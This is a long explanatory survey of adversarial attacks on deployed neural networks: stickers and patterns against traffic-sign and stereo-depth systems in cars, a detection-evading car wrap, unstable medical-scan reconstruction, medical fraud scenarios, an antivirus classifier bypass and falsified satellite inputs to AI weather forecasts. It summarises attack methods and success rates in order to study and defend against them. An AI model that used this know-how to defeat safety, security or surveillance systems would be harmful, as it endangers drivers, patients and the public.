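The developer also has to estimate p from a limited number of runs, so the certificate holds only with a stated level of confidence. Showing with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99 takes 688 noisy copies if the network gives the same answer for all of them, and more if it doesn't. Certifying every frame from a camera that records 30 frames per second would take at least 20,640 runs of the network per second.

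## Testing vehicles and cameras outside the laboratory

Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can usually alter only the sign, not the camera's images. The alteration must still make the network give a wrong answer after the camera captures the sign, and the car's software must then act on that answer.

### From a printed pattern to a car's behaviour

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list the main obstacles for someone who alters a road sign:

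- The camera's distance and angle change as the car moves, and light and weather vary too.
- The attacker can't alter the background, which changes with the viewpoint.
- The camera has to be able to record the change. A perturbation of one brightness level, like the panda's, may be too faint.
- A printer can reproduce only some colours, and those only approximately.

A camera has a fixed number of pixels, so it captures less detail on a sign that is farther away. If its image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, each pixel covers about 6 millimetres at a distance of 10 metres, and a stop sign 76 centimetres wide spans about 126 pixels. At 50 metres, each pixel covers about 3 centimetres and the sign spans 25 pixels. Any detail finer than 3 centimetres then blends into its surroundings.

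A pattern that fools the network may not change how the car behaves. Cars typically use a detector, a network that finds and names the objects in an image. Other software may then compare several frames before the car displays a sign or brakes. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking objects from frame to frame makes attacks harder but doesn't stop carefully designed ones. It therefore helps to distinguish fooling the network alone (model-level success) from making the product that contains it misbehave (system-level success). Making a detector miss a stop sign in one frame is a model-level success. If the car never shows the sign to the driver, the attack has succeeded at system level.

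### The dispute over moving cameras

In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone and found that a network still misclassified them. The same year, Sharif and colleagues fooled a face-recognition system with printed glasses. Both teams took their photographs from a short distance.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that such attacks would fail against a moving camera. They photographed stop signs from a car, altered the images to fool the YOLO detector, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. The prints were much smaller than real signs, so these distances correspond to several metres on the road. The table shows how often YOLO found the printed sign.

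| Printed stop sign | Found at 0.5 m | Found at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Altered with one large gradient step | 57% | 29% |
| Altered with 20 smaller gradient steps | 29% | 27% |
| Altered with Szegedy and colleagues' method | 34% | 33% |

At 0.5 metres, the many-step attack more than halved the detection rate. At 1.5 metres, YOLO detected the altered signs about as often as the unaltered ones. By the team's measure, between 82% and 93% of the attacks on the detector stopped working at that distance, depending on the method. However, YOLO also missed 72% of the unaltered signs there, so the test could reveal little harm from the perturbations.

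The team also attacked a separate traffic-sign classifier, and one attack worked better from farther away. The one-step perturbations stopped working in 70% of cases at 0.5 metres but in only 22% at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues thought this was because these perturbations had a coarser pattern, which a camera can still record from a distance.

The researchers then attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely got the altered signs wrong. It called one of them a "sports ball" in two frames and identified it correctly in the rest. They argued that a car could therefore take a majority vote over the frames and would usually reach the right answer. They left open whether anyone could build an adversarial example that worked from most viewpoints, and said that if not, such examples might be "a curiosity with little practical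 impact".

None of the attacks tested accounted for distance or angle when computing the perturbation. The experiment showed that attacks designed for a single image fail on the road, but it couldn't show that an attack designed for varying distances and angles would also fail.

### Designing a pattern for many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, designed such an attack by including the changes of view in the search. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation, looks for an altered surface pattern x′ that gives the highest value of

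average over t of [ log P(target class | t(x′)) − λ × distance between t(x′) and t(x) ].

Here x is the object's original surface pattern, and t is a random view of the object. P is the probability that the network assigns to the wrong class the attacker wants. The distance is the visible difference between the two patterns, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises it. The search repeats four steps:

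1. Choose a batch of random views that differ in distance, angle, lighting and background. For a real object, also vary the camera noise and the printed colours.
2. Calculate how the object would look in each view. Every pixel is a weighted sum of points on the surface pattern plus a constant, so the gradient with respect to the pattern is easy to compute.
3. Average the gradients over all the views.
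4. Change the surface pattern slightly in the direction of the average.

Suppose one change raises the log-probability of the target class by 3 from the front but lowers it by 4 from the side. Its average effect is negative, so the search rejects it. A change that raises the log-probability by only 1 from both angles is more useful.

In simulations with 200 combinations of object and target class, the network assigned the target class to an average of 83.4% of random views. Athalye and colleagues then 3D-printed a turtle designed to make the network classify it as a rifle, and a baseball designed to make it predict espresso. They photographed each object 100 times from various viewpoints.

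| Printed object | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network always correctly classified printed copies without the altered pattern. This answered the question Lu and colleagues had left open, at least for a classifier whose weights the attacker knows. Athalye and colleagues also found that fooling a classifier across a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation, which is easier for people to see.

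### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues applied the same idea to full-sized road signs. They averaged over computer-generated variations and also over real photographs of a sign, taken at different distances and angles and in different light, because simulated views may miss some physical effects.

They also restricted the perturbation to a few patches that could pass for graffiti. To choose where to put the patches, they first searched for changes across the whole sign while penalising the total change, which concentrated the perturbation in the most vulnerable areas. They then placed black and white stickers there and ran the search again. An extra penalty discouraged colours that a printer can't reproduce.

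They tested two classifiers they had trained themselves, one on American signs and one mainly on German signs. The target was a 45 mph speed-limit sign for the first and an 80 km/h sign for the second. The table shows how often each classifier gave the target answer.

| Classifier and alteration | Camera at fixed positions | Video from a moving car |
|---|---|---|
| American signs, poster covering the whole sign | 100% | 100% |
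| American signs, stickers | 100% | 84.8% |
| German signs, stickers | 80% | 87.5% |

The stationary tests used 15 combinations of distance and angle, with distances from 5 to 40 feet. In the driving tests, the car approached along a straight track at up to 20 mph, and the classifier processed every tenth frame. It misclassified 84.8% of those frames, so a majority vote across them would also have been wrong.

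The tests still left out much of what a car has to do. The researchers knew the classifiers' weights and cropped each image to the sign by hand. When they cropped less precisely, the American-sign classifier gave a wrong answer about 90% of the time and the wrong answer the researchers intended about 70% of the time. It also assigned lower probabilities to its wrong answers than the classifier in the panda example did. At one position it gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 37% and "Stop" 31%, so a small change in the scene might have restored the right answer.

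A detector has to find a sign as well as classify it. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), which proposes putting a dotted sticker on the camera instead of the sign, Lu and colleagues replied that stickers on signs did not fool the best detectors of the time. By December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry had themselves fooled two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). They also made physical objects that fooled detectors, although their method needed large perturbations.

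These experiments showed that physical adversarial examples can fool both classifiers and detectors. They didn't show whether a pattern designed using a public neural network would fool a production car, whose software the attacker can't inspect.

### Four commercial cars on a rooftop

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested physical attacks on sign recognition in four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. The four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but the researchers withheld which result belongs to which car. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, with one car doing both, for a total of five functions.

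The team tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs with three published attacks: the detector version of Eykholt and colleagues' stickers (2018), one by Zhao and colleagues (2019) and one by Jia and colleagues (2022). They built each attack on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on it transferring to the cars' unknown networks. Three attacks, two detectors and five functions gave 30 combinations.

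For each combination, they drove towards the sign three times on the roof of a parking structure, starting about 50 metres away and driving at 5 mph. They tested only on sunny afternoons and measured the light to keep conditions similar. They counted an attack on a stop sign as successful if the car didn't display the sign before passing it, and an attack on a speed limit sign as successful if the car wasn't displaying the limit as it passed.

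| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Successful runs against the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 3 of 30 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 3 of 30 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 30 |
| All three | 51.6% (average) | 6 of 90 (6.67%) |

The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. All six successes involved one car's stop-sign function. Two of the patterns made it miss the sign in all three runs, and the other four patterns had no effect on it. The same car recognised every altered speed-limit sign. A buyer who saw only the average success rate of 6.67% would not know that one function had a repeatable weakness. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to the manufacturer.

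Success against research networks was also a poor predictor of success against the cars. Jia and colleagues' attack had the highest published transfer rate and had reportedly worked on a commercial car, but it failed on all four cars tested. The attack with the lowest published rate worked every time in one combination. Testers who choose an attack by its published rate may therefore miss the one that works against their product.

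Errors in reproducing the attacks probably don't explain the failures. None of the original teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. Under the original white-box conditions, the rebuilt versions succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, close to or above the published rates. The cars also couldn't have relied on maps for the right answers, because the signs were on the roof only during the tests.

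With only three runs per combination, an individual failed combination doesn't prove that a car is safe from that attack. An attack that works 63% of the time would still fail all three runs about 5% of the time. Collecting more runs is difficult outdoors. The team needed over two hours per car, and ten times as many runs would have lasted through large changes in daylight.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too generous because it includes all sales by five brands, while the team tested only four brands and one model from each.

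When it announced the study, UC Irvine (2025) listed ignored road signs, emergency braking and speeding as possible consequences of such attacks. The tests measured only what the cars displayed. Whether a missing display leads to a collision depends on the driver and on how much of the driving the car does itself.

### How remembering a sign changes the odds

Published rates usually give the share of video frames in which an attack fools the network, whereas Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches to a sign in their car tests. The two measures differ greatly if the car stores what it has already detected.

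To test whether the cars kept a sign in memory after it disappeared, the researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds. Then they drove past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars responded in every run as if the sign were still there. Ordinary tracking software typically keeps an object in memory for at most about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

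With this kind of memory, someone hiding a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could register it. Someone making a false sign appear has to succeed only once. If there are m such moments, and the attack succeeds at each one independently with probability x, then

- the probability of hiding the sign for the whole approach is xᵐ;
- the probability of making a false sign appear is 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

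| Independent detection moments | Hiding a sign, 90% success at each | Making a false sign appear, 10% success at each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 4 | 66% | 34% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

Over 20 moments, the attack that scores very well in a frame-by-frame test usually fails, while the one that scores poorly usually works. To hide a sign on 90% of approaches, an attacker would need a success rate of about 99.5% at each of the 20 moments.

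A slower car has more chances to detect a sign. The cars tested needed to detect a sign for at most one second to store it in memory. Covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If each second counts as one chance, the cars had up to 22 chances in the rooftop tests, while a car at 30 mph would have about four. The attacks might therefore hide signs more often at normal speeds than they did in the rooftop tests.

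Real detection moments aren't fully independent, because consecutive frames look alike. If all the moments succeeded or failed together, the hiding attack would work on 90% of approaches and the false sign on 10%, however many moments there were. The true figures probably lie between these and the ones in the table.

Wang and colleagues used a version of the formula that lets the success rate vary with distance. They tested the attacks on public detectors whose weights the attacker knew, at distances up to 30 metres, and calculated the result for cars travelling at 25 to 35 mph.

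| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Calculated success per approach |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Eykholt and colleagues' attack fooled the detector almost every time from more than 20 metres away, but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres. A car that remembers earlier detections would probably register the sign in that closer range. Averaging over all distances hides this drop in the attack's success rate, so testers should report results separately for each distance range.

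Memory can't explain every failed attack, because the car without a memory resisted all six patterns, though it could recognise only stop signs. The car whose stop-sign function failed did have a memory. In many of the 28 failed combinations, the patterns may not have transferred well to the car's network.

The calculation also suggests that false signs need more testing. When Zhao and colleagues' patterns had to transfer to six other public networks, the calculated success rate was 12.4% for hiding a stop sign and 64.2% for making one appear. Wang and colleagues didn't test false signs on the four cars, so the 6.67% figure doesn't cover them.

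They also did not test patterns that turn one sign into another, which is the danger for the speed-limit camera in the example requirement given earlier. Whether such an attack succeeds depends on how the car's software handles conflicting readings. If a later reading replaces an earlier one, the attack has to work on the last stretch before the sign, but if the first reading stays, it has to work at the greatest distance from which the camera can read the sign. The developer knows which rule the car follows and can concentrate the tests on the corresponding distance.

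### Stereo cameras and repeating patterns

Some cars, drones and robots judge distance with a stereo camera, which consists of two cameras side by side. An object appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two images, and the shift is larger for closer objects. The software tries many possible shifts and picks the one for which the images match best. The distance is then

distance = (focal length in pixels × spacing between the cameras) / shift in pixels.

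Suppose two cameras are 12 centimetres apart and each has a focal length of 700 pixels. An object 7 metres away shifts by 700 × 0.12 / 7 = 12 pixels between their images. If the object has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, the images match almost equally well at shifts of 8, 12 and 16 pixels. These shifts correspond to distances of 10.5, 7 and 5.25 metres, so a tiny difference in the match can make the software choose the wrong distance.

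In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used simple repeating patterns to control the estimated distance of real obstacles. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was. They also tested a second commercial camera (the Intel RealSense D435), three neural networks and a system that combines stereo images with laser measurements.

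They also tested BM and SGBM, two widely used matching algorithms that contain no neural network, and found the same weakness. It comes from how these algorithms sample and match pixels, and the neural networks have a similar weakness. Replacing the network with a conventional algorithm would not remove the problem.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test at a controlled facility in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it seem closer than it was. Half a second of projection was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous-driving framework. The team showed that the attack could work at up to 40 km/h, but only in a simulator. The results show a danger for systems that rely on stereo vision, but they do not establish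 that a particular car on sale would brake.

At 40 km/h, a car travels about 5.6 metres in half a second. Emergency braking has to respond to brief evidence because waiting could cause a collision, so requiring several seconds of consistent readings isn't a practical defence. The attacker therefore needs to succeed only briefly, as with a car that stores the reading from a false sign. A sudden stop also endangers the vehicles behind.

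Some repeating patterns have little effect. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that a patch with a simple repeated pattern changed one distance estimate only from 7 metres to 7.1. Repeating patterns can also occur without an attacker, for example on a striped fence, so developers should include them in ordinary safety tests even if they consider an attack unlikely.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that existing defences didn't work. They proposed using the similarity scores from the matching process to detect when several distances fit almost equally well, and suppressing the wrong estimate. This addresses the ambiguity directly instead of adding more examples of stripes to the training data.

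### A car wrapped to avoid detection

Some people alter what a camera sees to protect their privacy. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes noRecognition, a project by the security professional Bill Swearingen. Its patterns leave a person or car visible in the recording but are meant to stop the software from recognising them. Swearingen's AI model generates a pattern, tests it on detection software and adjusts it if the software still recognises the object. He reported about 31 million tests and said the model had produced patterns that defeated all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried. According to Swearingen, these include software used in systems associated with Flock's licence-plate readers and Axon's body cameras.

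In August 2026, Swearingen and the video producers Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of the patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," he told the news site TechCrunch. Donut Media had not yet released its video when TechSpot published the story, so the evidence that the pattern worked on the street was his own statement. Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, called the project's results promising but noted significant gaps between simulation and real-world use.

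More simulated tests can't show whether the wrap works against cameras on the street. Millions of attempts against the same 11 programs mainly show how well the search works on those programs, and a camera company may have retrained the software or added further checks. Jia and colleagues' traffic-sign attack also looked strong on public networks but failed on all four cars. In a convincing street test, researchers would drive the same car past the camera many times with and without the wrap, at different times of day, and count how often the system recorded the vehicle. They would also count how often it read the licence plate, because a camera that fails to recognise the car can still identify it from the plate.

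## Failures in medicine, security software and forecasting

Hospitals use neural networks to produce and interpret scans, security companies use them to detect malicious software, and weather services are starting to use them for forecasts. As with vehicles, most evidence of failure comes from experiments. But researchers have also bypassed a commercial security product, and medical networks have added false features to scans even when no one was attacking them.

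### False structures in medical scans

An MRI scanner measures the strengths of many wave patterns that add up to an image of the body. Taking fewer measurements shortens the scan, but many different images then fit the data. A reconstruction network produces one of these images, based on the scans it was trained on. Networks also help reconstruct CT images, which a scanner computes from X-rays taken at many angles. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in imaging diagnosis of liver tumors*, the major manufacturers now sell scanners with this kind of software.

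Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six research networks. If x is the true image, A converts it into measurements and f is the network, then the reconstruction is f(Ax). The team used gradients to search for a perturbation r that gives a high value of

½‖f(Ax + Ar) − f(Ax)‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖².

The first term measures how much the reconstruction changes. The second penalises large perturbations, and λ sets the balance between the two.

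The researchers also added playing-card symbols and letters to the images, to represent small details such as tumours, and checked whether the reconstructed images still showed them. Finally, they varied the number of measurements, since a scanner's operator may choose a different number from the one used in training.

| Network | Effect of tiny perturbations | Added symbols | Effect of more measurements |
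|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP (MRI) | Image deforms and an added heart disappears | Preserved | Network accepts only a fixed number |
| Deep MRI | Severe false structures | Preserved | Better image |
| MRI-VN | Severe false structures | Partly lost | No improvement |
| DAGAN (MRI) | – | Badly blurred | Worse image |
| Med 50 (CT) | Severe false structures | – | Worse image |
| Ell 50 (CT) | – | All lost | Worse image |

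Ell 50's developers trained it only on pictures of ellipses, so its result is weak evidence about hospital software. Deep MRI is more worrying. It preserved the symbols and made good use of extra measurements, so it would have passed two of the three tests, yet tiny perturbations badly distorted its images. The smallest perturbation may be the most dangerous, because it produced false structures that a doctor would find hard to recognise as errors. The largest distorted the image so much that a doctor would probably have rejected it.

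The same perturbations had no effect on a conventional reconstruction method, which relies on mathematical assumptions about images instead of training. The team hadn't designed the perturbations to defeat that method, so this result alone doesn't prove that it is stable. But such methods often have proofs of stability, so the networks were unstable on a problem that has a stable solution. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* later addressed this puzzle with its proofs about networks that exist but can't be computed.

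The experiment showed that a slightly altered measurement can produce a wrong image. It didn't test whether doctors would then make a wrong diagnosis, or measure how often such errors occur in practice. Equipment noise or a slight movement by the patient could cause a harmful perturbation, but random changes are rarely the most harmful ones. Antun and colleagues accept that the errors may be rare and call for statistical tests of each network with each pattern of measurements.

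### Invented features without an attacker

The 2020 fastMRI challenge, run by researchers at Facebook and New York University, showed that reconstruction networks can invent features even when nobody searches for inputs that cause errors. The organisers removed three-quarters or seven-eighths of the measurements from each of 894 complete brain scans, and competing teams reconstructed the images from the rest (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020, *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*). The organisers scored each reconstruction by its structural similarity (SSIM) to the image from the complete scan, where 1 means identical. Six radiologists then examined the best teams' images in 18 cases.

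One network drew a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. Another added a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled gap, and a third added what looked like a fold in the brain's surface or a large vessel. Some networks made an abnormality look like a normal structure, which could lead a doctor to miss a disease.

These images had high SSIM scores. In 16 of the 18 cases, the finalist with the highest SSIM also got the best average rating from the radiologists. But SSIM averages over the whole image, and an invented vessel or missing lesion may affect very little of it. A 5-by-5-pixel lesion covers only 0.02% of a 320-by-320-pixel image. Muckley and colleagues knew of no automatic method for detecting invented features.

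The challenge tested research networks on real patients' scans, but no patient's treatment depended on the reconstructions. Some errors would probably not have affected a patient's care even in clinical use, because several radiologists said that none of the images made with seven-eighths of the measurements missing would be acceptable. The false vessel near the staples is harder to dismiss, because it appeared with only three-quarters of the measurements missing, and radiologists generally found those images much better.

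Similar concerns apply to commercial CT scanners that use networks to lower the radiation dose. The review *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* warns that small, faint lesions can become harder to see at very low doses even when measurements of image noise look good, and recommends testing whether people reading the scans can still find particular lesions. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* points out that researchers haven't agreed on what counts as an invented feature. This makes it difficult for now to compare how often different products produce them.

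### A network that helps to set the radiation dose

An unstable network could affect patients even if it never processes their scans. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that imitates human observers by locating small cylinders in CT scans of a plastic test block and giving a confidence rating for each. Hospitals could use these ratings to find the lowest radiation dose that still shows enough detail.

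A hospital might choose too low a dose and miss lesions if the network wrongly rated faint cylinders as visible, or give patients more radiation than they need if it rated visible cylinders as missing. Balli and colleagues used white-box attacks and tested only whether altered images change the network's output.

The one-step attack FGSM changed the visibility rating of up to 75% of images, using perturbations that the researchers describe as imperceptible. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 52% of images. Adversarial training reduced that rate to 7%, and the network still performed its task about as well as before.

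The 7% figure probably understates the model's vulnerability. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed limit on the size of a perturbation, so a thorough search should succeed at least as often as FGSM. Yet after adversarial training, FGSM still changed the rating of about 60% of images with a perturbation limit of about 0.1. The training clearly helped against smaller perturbations, since FGSM almost never succeeded with limits below about 0.01.

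No one has an obvious reason to attack this network, so the results are more useful as a test of its stability. A hospital could also limit the damage by having people check a sample of the images before it changes the dose.

### Motives for altering medical images

A diagnosis can determine who gets paid, which gives some people a reason to manipulate it. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, cite an estimate that medical fraud in the United States cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. They describe several hypothetical uses of adversarial examples:

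- A dermatologist alters photographs of harmless moles so that an insurer's network approves payment for surgery.
- A drug company alters scans so that tumours appear to shrink during a trial.
- An insurer alters images of mild eye disease so that it doesn't have to pay for treatment.

In the dermatologist's case, the altered photograph leads to a false diagnosis of cancer and an unnecessary operation. The motive exists in practice, since a Florida court sentenced a dermatologist to 22 years in prison after more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

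An insurer could catch a fraudster who submits a photograph of someone else's cancer, because many medical images are almost as distinctive as fingerprints. The insurer could notice that the picture shows a different patient or that someone has submitted it before. An adversarial example avoids this problem because it is made from the patient's own image. Borderline cases are especially suitable because experts may disagree about the diagnosis anyway.

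To test such attacks, the researchers trained three classifiers similar to leading published ones. They altered the images using 20 steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.02. For the black-box test, they built the adversarial examples on a separate network of the same design.

| Diagnosis | Clean accuracy | White-box attack | Black-box attack | Average confidence: unaltered images | Average confidence: white-box attack |
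|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye damage from diabetes | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% | 90.4% | 100% |
| Collapsed lung | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% | 96.1% | 100% |
| Skin cancer | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% | 94.1% | 100% |

As with the panda, sending only low-confidence cases to a human would not have stopped the white-box attacks. The black-box results are also serious, although they assume the attacker can guess the network's design. Finlayson and colleagues consider this realistic because most published medical classifiers adapt one of a few standard networks.

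They suggest that imaging devices should store a hash of each image when they take it. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it would almost certainly change if someone altered the image later. This would expose the dermatologist's edited photographs. Hashing wouldn't help if someone placed a patterned patch on the lens, because the original image would already contain the pattern. In the experiment, digitally added patches reduced accuracy to below 1% when the attacker knew the network and below 10% when the attacker didn't.

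*Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) brought the argument to a wider audience in *Science* and extended it to written records, where a doctor might choose synonyms that change the output of a hypothetical program for assessing opioid risk. When Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019) announced the article, it noted that adversarial examples had yet to make a significant impact outside research.

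Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects that adversarial inputs look much like the workarounds people use to correct a system's mistakes, and that the proposed remedies may do more harm than good. For example, a doctor might reword a note because the software would otherwise wrongly deny a patient pain relief. A rule that treated all such rewording as fraud would leave the original error in place. Storing hashes of images is easier to justify, because it makes changes to an image detectable without preventing a doctor from challenging the software's answer.

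### A bypass of an antivirus product

In July 2019, security researchers disclosed a way to get malicious files past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product from BlackBerry's Cylance business. The product used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or harmless, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The researchers worked out which properties of a file influenced the network, then found simple changes that caused it to classify most known malicious files as harmless.

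SC Media's *Cylance Protect AV vulnerability patched* reports that the attack worked about 85% of the time and lists Dridex, Gh0stRAT and Zeus among the malware families that evaded detection. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, also issued an alert, *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), urging users to install the fix.

The test used a product already on sale. In a real attack, the product would rate the altered file as harmless, and the file would then run on the victim's computer and steal or damage data. The public notices describe this possibility but report no attack on a customer.

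Three days after the disclosure, BlackBerry (2019) disputed how serious the bypass was, saying that the technique was not universal and defeated only one of the product's anti-malware components, in certain circumstances. The company had already corrected the version of the classifier that ran on its own servers, and promised an update for customers' computers within days. Fooling the classifier does not necessarily defeat the whole product, so to judge the danger, a customer would need to know how many of the altered files also got past the other components.

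Even so, the case shows a risk of relying heavily on one learned model. The same kind of change worked on unrelated families of malware, so criminals wouldn't have needed a new trick for each one. Security companies can correct a classifier quickly, as BlackBerry did, but customers remain exposed until they receive the update.

A norm budget would not have covered this weakness. Carlini points out in the talk *Adversarial attacks that matter* that such limits don't matter for malware, because the altered file only has to keep working. An attacker may therefore be able to change a large part of it. A more useful test before release would alter known malware in many ways that keep it working, including tricks as simple as those in the phishing-detector study, and check whether the whole product still blocks it.

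### Altered weather observations

AI forecasting models use past weather data to learn how the atmosphere changes. Google's GenCast takes two recent states of the global atmosphere, predicts the state 12 hours later, and repeats the process to forecast further ahead. It starts each prediction from random noise and refines it in many steps, so running it several times gives a range of possible forecasts. Its inputs come from data assimilation, which combines measurements from nearly 100 satellites and from weather stations, balloons, ships and aircraft into values on a global grid.

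*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) tested whether someone who controlled one satellite could falsify GenCast's forecasts. It used a version of GenCast with 65,160 grid points and more than five million values for each state of the atmosphere. The attacker knew the model's weights, which is realistic because developers have published the weights of many leading forecasting models.

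Calculating a gradient through all 40 refinement steps of each prediction would take too much computing, so the team approximated those steps with two at randomly chosen noise levels. They repeated the search 50 times, adjusting the perturbation each time, and let it increase the noise in the data by at most 0.25% of the normal background error. This was a cautious limit, since they estimated that an average satellite accounts for more than 1% of the observation error.

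The researchers describe the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, but this figure reflects the amount of noise added. The changes were spread across the whole grid. One satellite could influence the whole grid because it passes over nearly every point on Earth about twice a day.

They chose 100 cities and random dates in 2022, and tried to produce false forecasts of extreme weather two days ahead. Weather counted as extreme if its deviation from normal was in roughly the top 1%.

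| Forecast | Average noise increase needed for a false extreme | Average change with a 0.25% noise increase |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | About 0.08% | +30.7 metres per second |
| Temperature | About 0.08% | +24.6 °C |
| Rain over 12 hours | Less than 0.05% | +221 mm |

A wind increase of 30.7 metres per second (111 km/h) is enough to make an ordinary day look like a hurricane. The attack could also hide real events. When the team altered the data from before Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, GenCast predicted that the storm would release its rain over the sea and weaken before landfall. Other perturbations removed the 2006 European heat wave from the forecast and moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans. Such errors could cause unnecessary evacuations or leave people unprepared for a real storm.

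All of this was simulated with past weather data. The team altered the grid after data assimilation, whereas a real attacker would have to alter the satellite's measurements and predict how assimilation would change them. Weather services also update their forecasts continually, so the attacker would have to keep up the deception until people acted on it. Without the model's weights, the attack would be far slower, since trying 1,000 inputs on a system that makes one forecast every 12 hours would take 500 days.

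Imgrund and colleagues didn't run the altered data through a conventional forecasting model, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere. Small differences can grow in such models too, so the experiment doesn't show how much more vulnerable the neural network is.

*Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the predicted path of a cyclone. Google's GraphCast model produced the forecast, and a separate program with fixed rules located the cyclone in it. In one example, the attack moved the predicted path of Hurricane Maria towards an area with many oil refineries, which could help someone profit from changes in energy prices.

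The same paper mentions two incidents outside the laboratory. In 2014, intruders broke into computers at the US weather agency NOAA and disrupted its satellite data. More recently, French authorities investigated suspected tampering with temperature sensors at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris, after unusual readings coincided with profitable bets on the weather. The paper doesn't report that either case involved adversarial examples, but the incidents are evidence that people can interfere with weather data and may have a financial reason to do so.

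### Safeguards for forecasts

Existing quality checks compare each measurement with its neighbours and with earlier forecasts. They are suited to catching a sudden spike at one sensor, but the changes made to GenCast's inputs were much smaller. Imgrund and colleagues tried a statistical test for extra noise, assuming that the defender knew the normal noise level exactly. The test detected only 3.07% of the attacks on wind forecasts, 2.96% of those on temperature and 0.20% of those on rain.

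A weather service could check every extreme AI forecast against a physical model. This might expose a false storm, but it wouldn't catch a real storm hidden from the AI forecast, because a forecast of ordinary weather wouldn't trigger the check. Comparing every AI forecast with the physical model would cover both cases. Forecasters would still have to investigate each disagreement, since the AI model sometimes predicts a real storm earlier than the physical model does.

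Another option is to run the forecast several more times, leaving out a different operator's satellites each time. Forecasters could then look more closely at any storm that appeared or vanished when one source was missing. This would take more computing and might miss an attacker who controlled several sources, and these experiments did not test it. Using only trusted sources also reduces the risk, but may make forecasts less accurate.

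### Which failures an accuracy test would find

The failures fall into four groups, and one incident can belong to several.

| Failure | Examples | Would an ordinary accuracy test find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | Malware rated harmless, a hidden cyclone, a lost detail in a scan | Not if an attacker caused it. It could find lost details if testers score them separately. |
| False alarm | A false hurricane, a harmless mole classified as cancer | Only errors that also occur on unaltered inputs. |
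| Invented detail | A false blood vessel in a brain scan | The test images may contain it, but an average score can hide it. |
| Misplaced confidence | Wrong diagnoses with 100% confidence | No. Testers have to compare confidence with correctness, including on altered inputs. |

Invented details are the clearest case of a failure that occurred in ordinary test data but was not reflected in the score. The fastMRI organisers found them by asking radiologists to examine how each image showed disease. A developer can do the same without designing an attack, although radiologists only have time to check a limited number of images.

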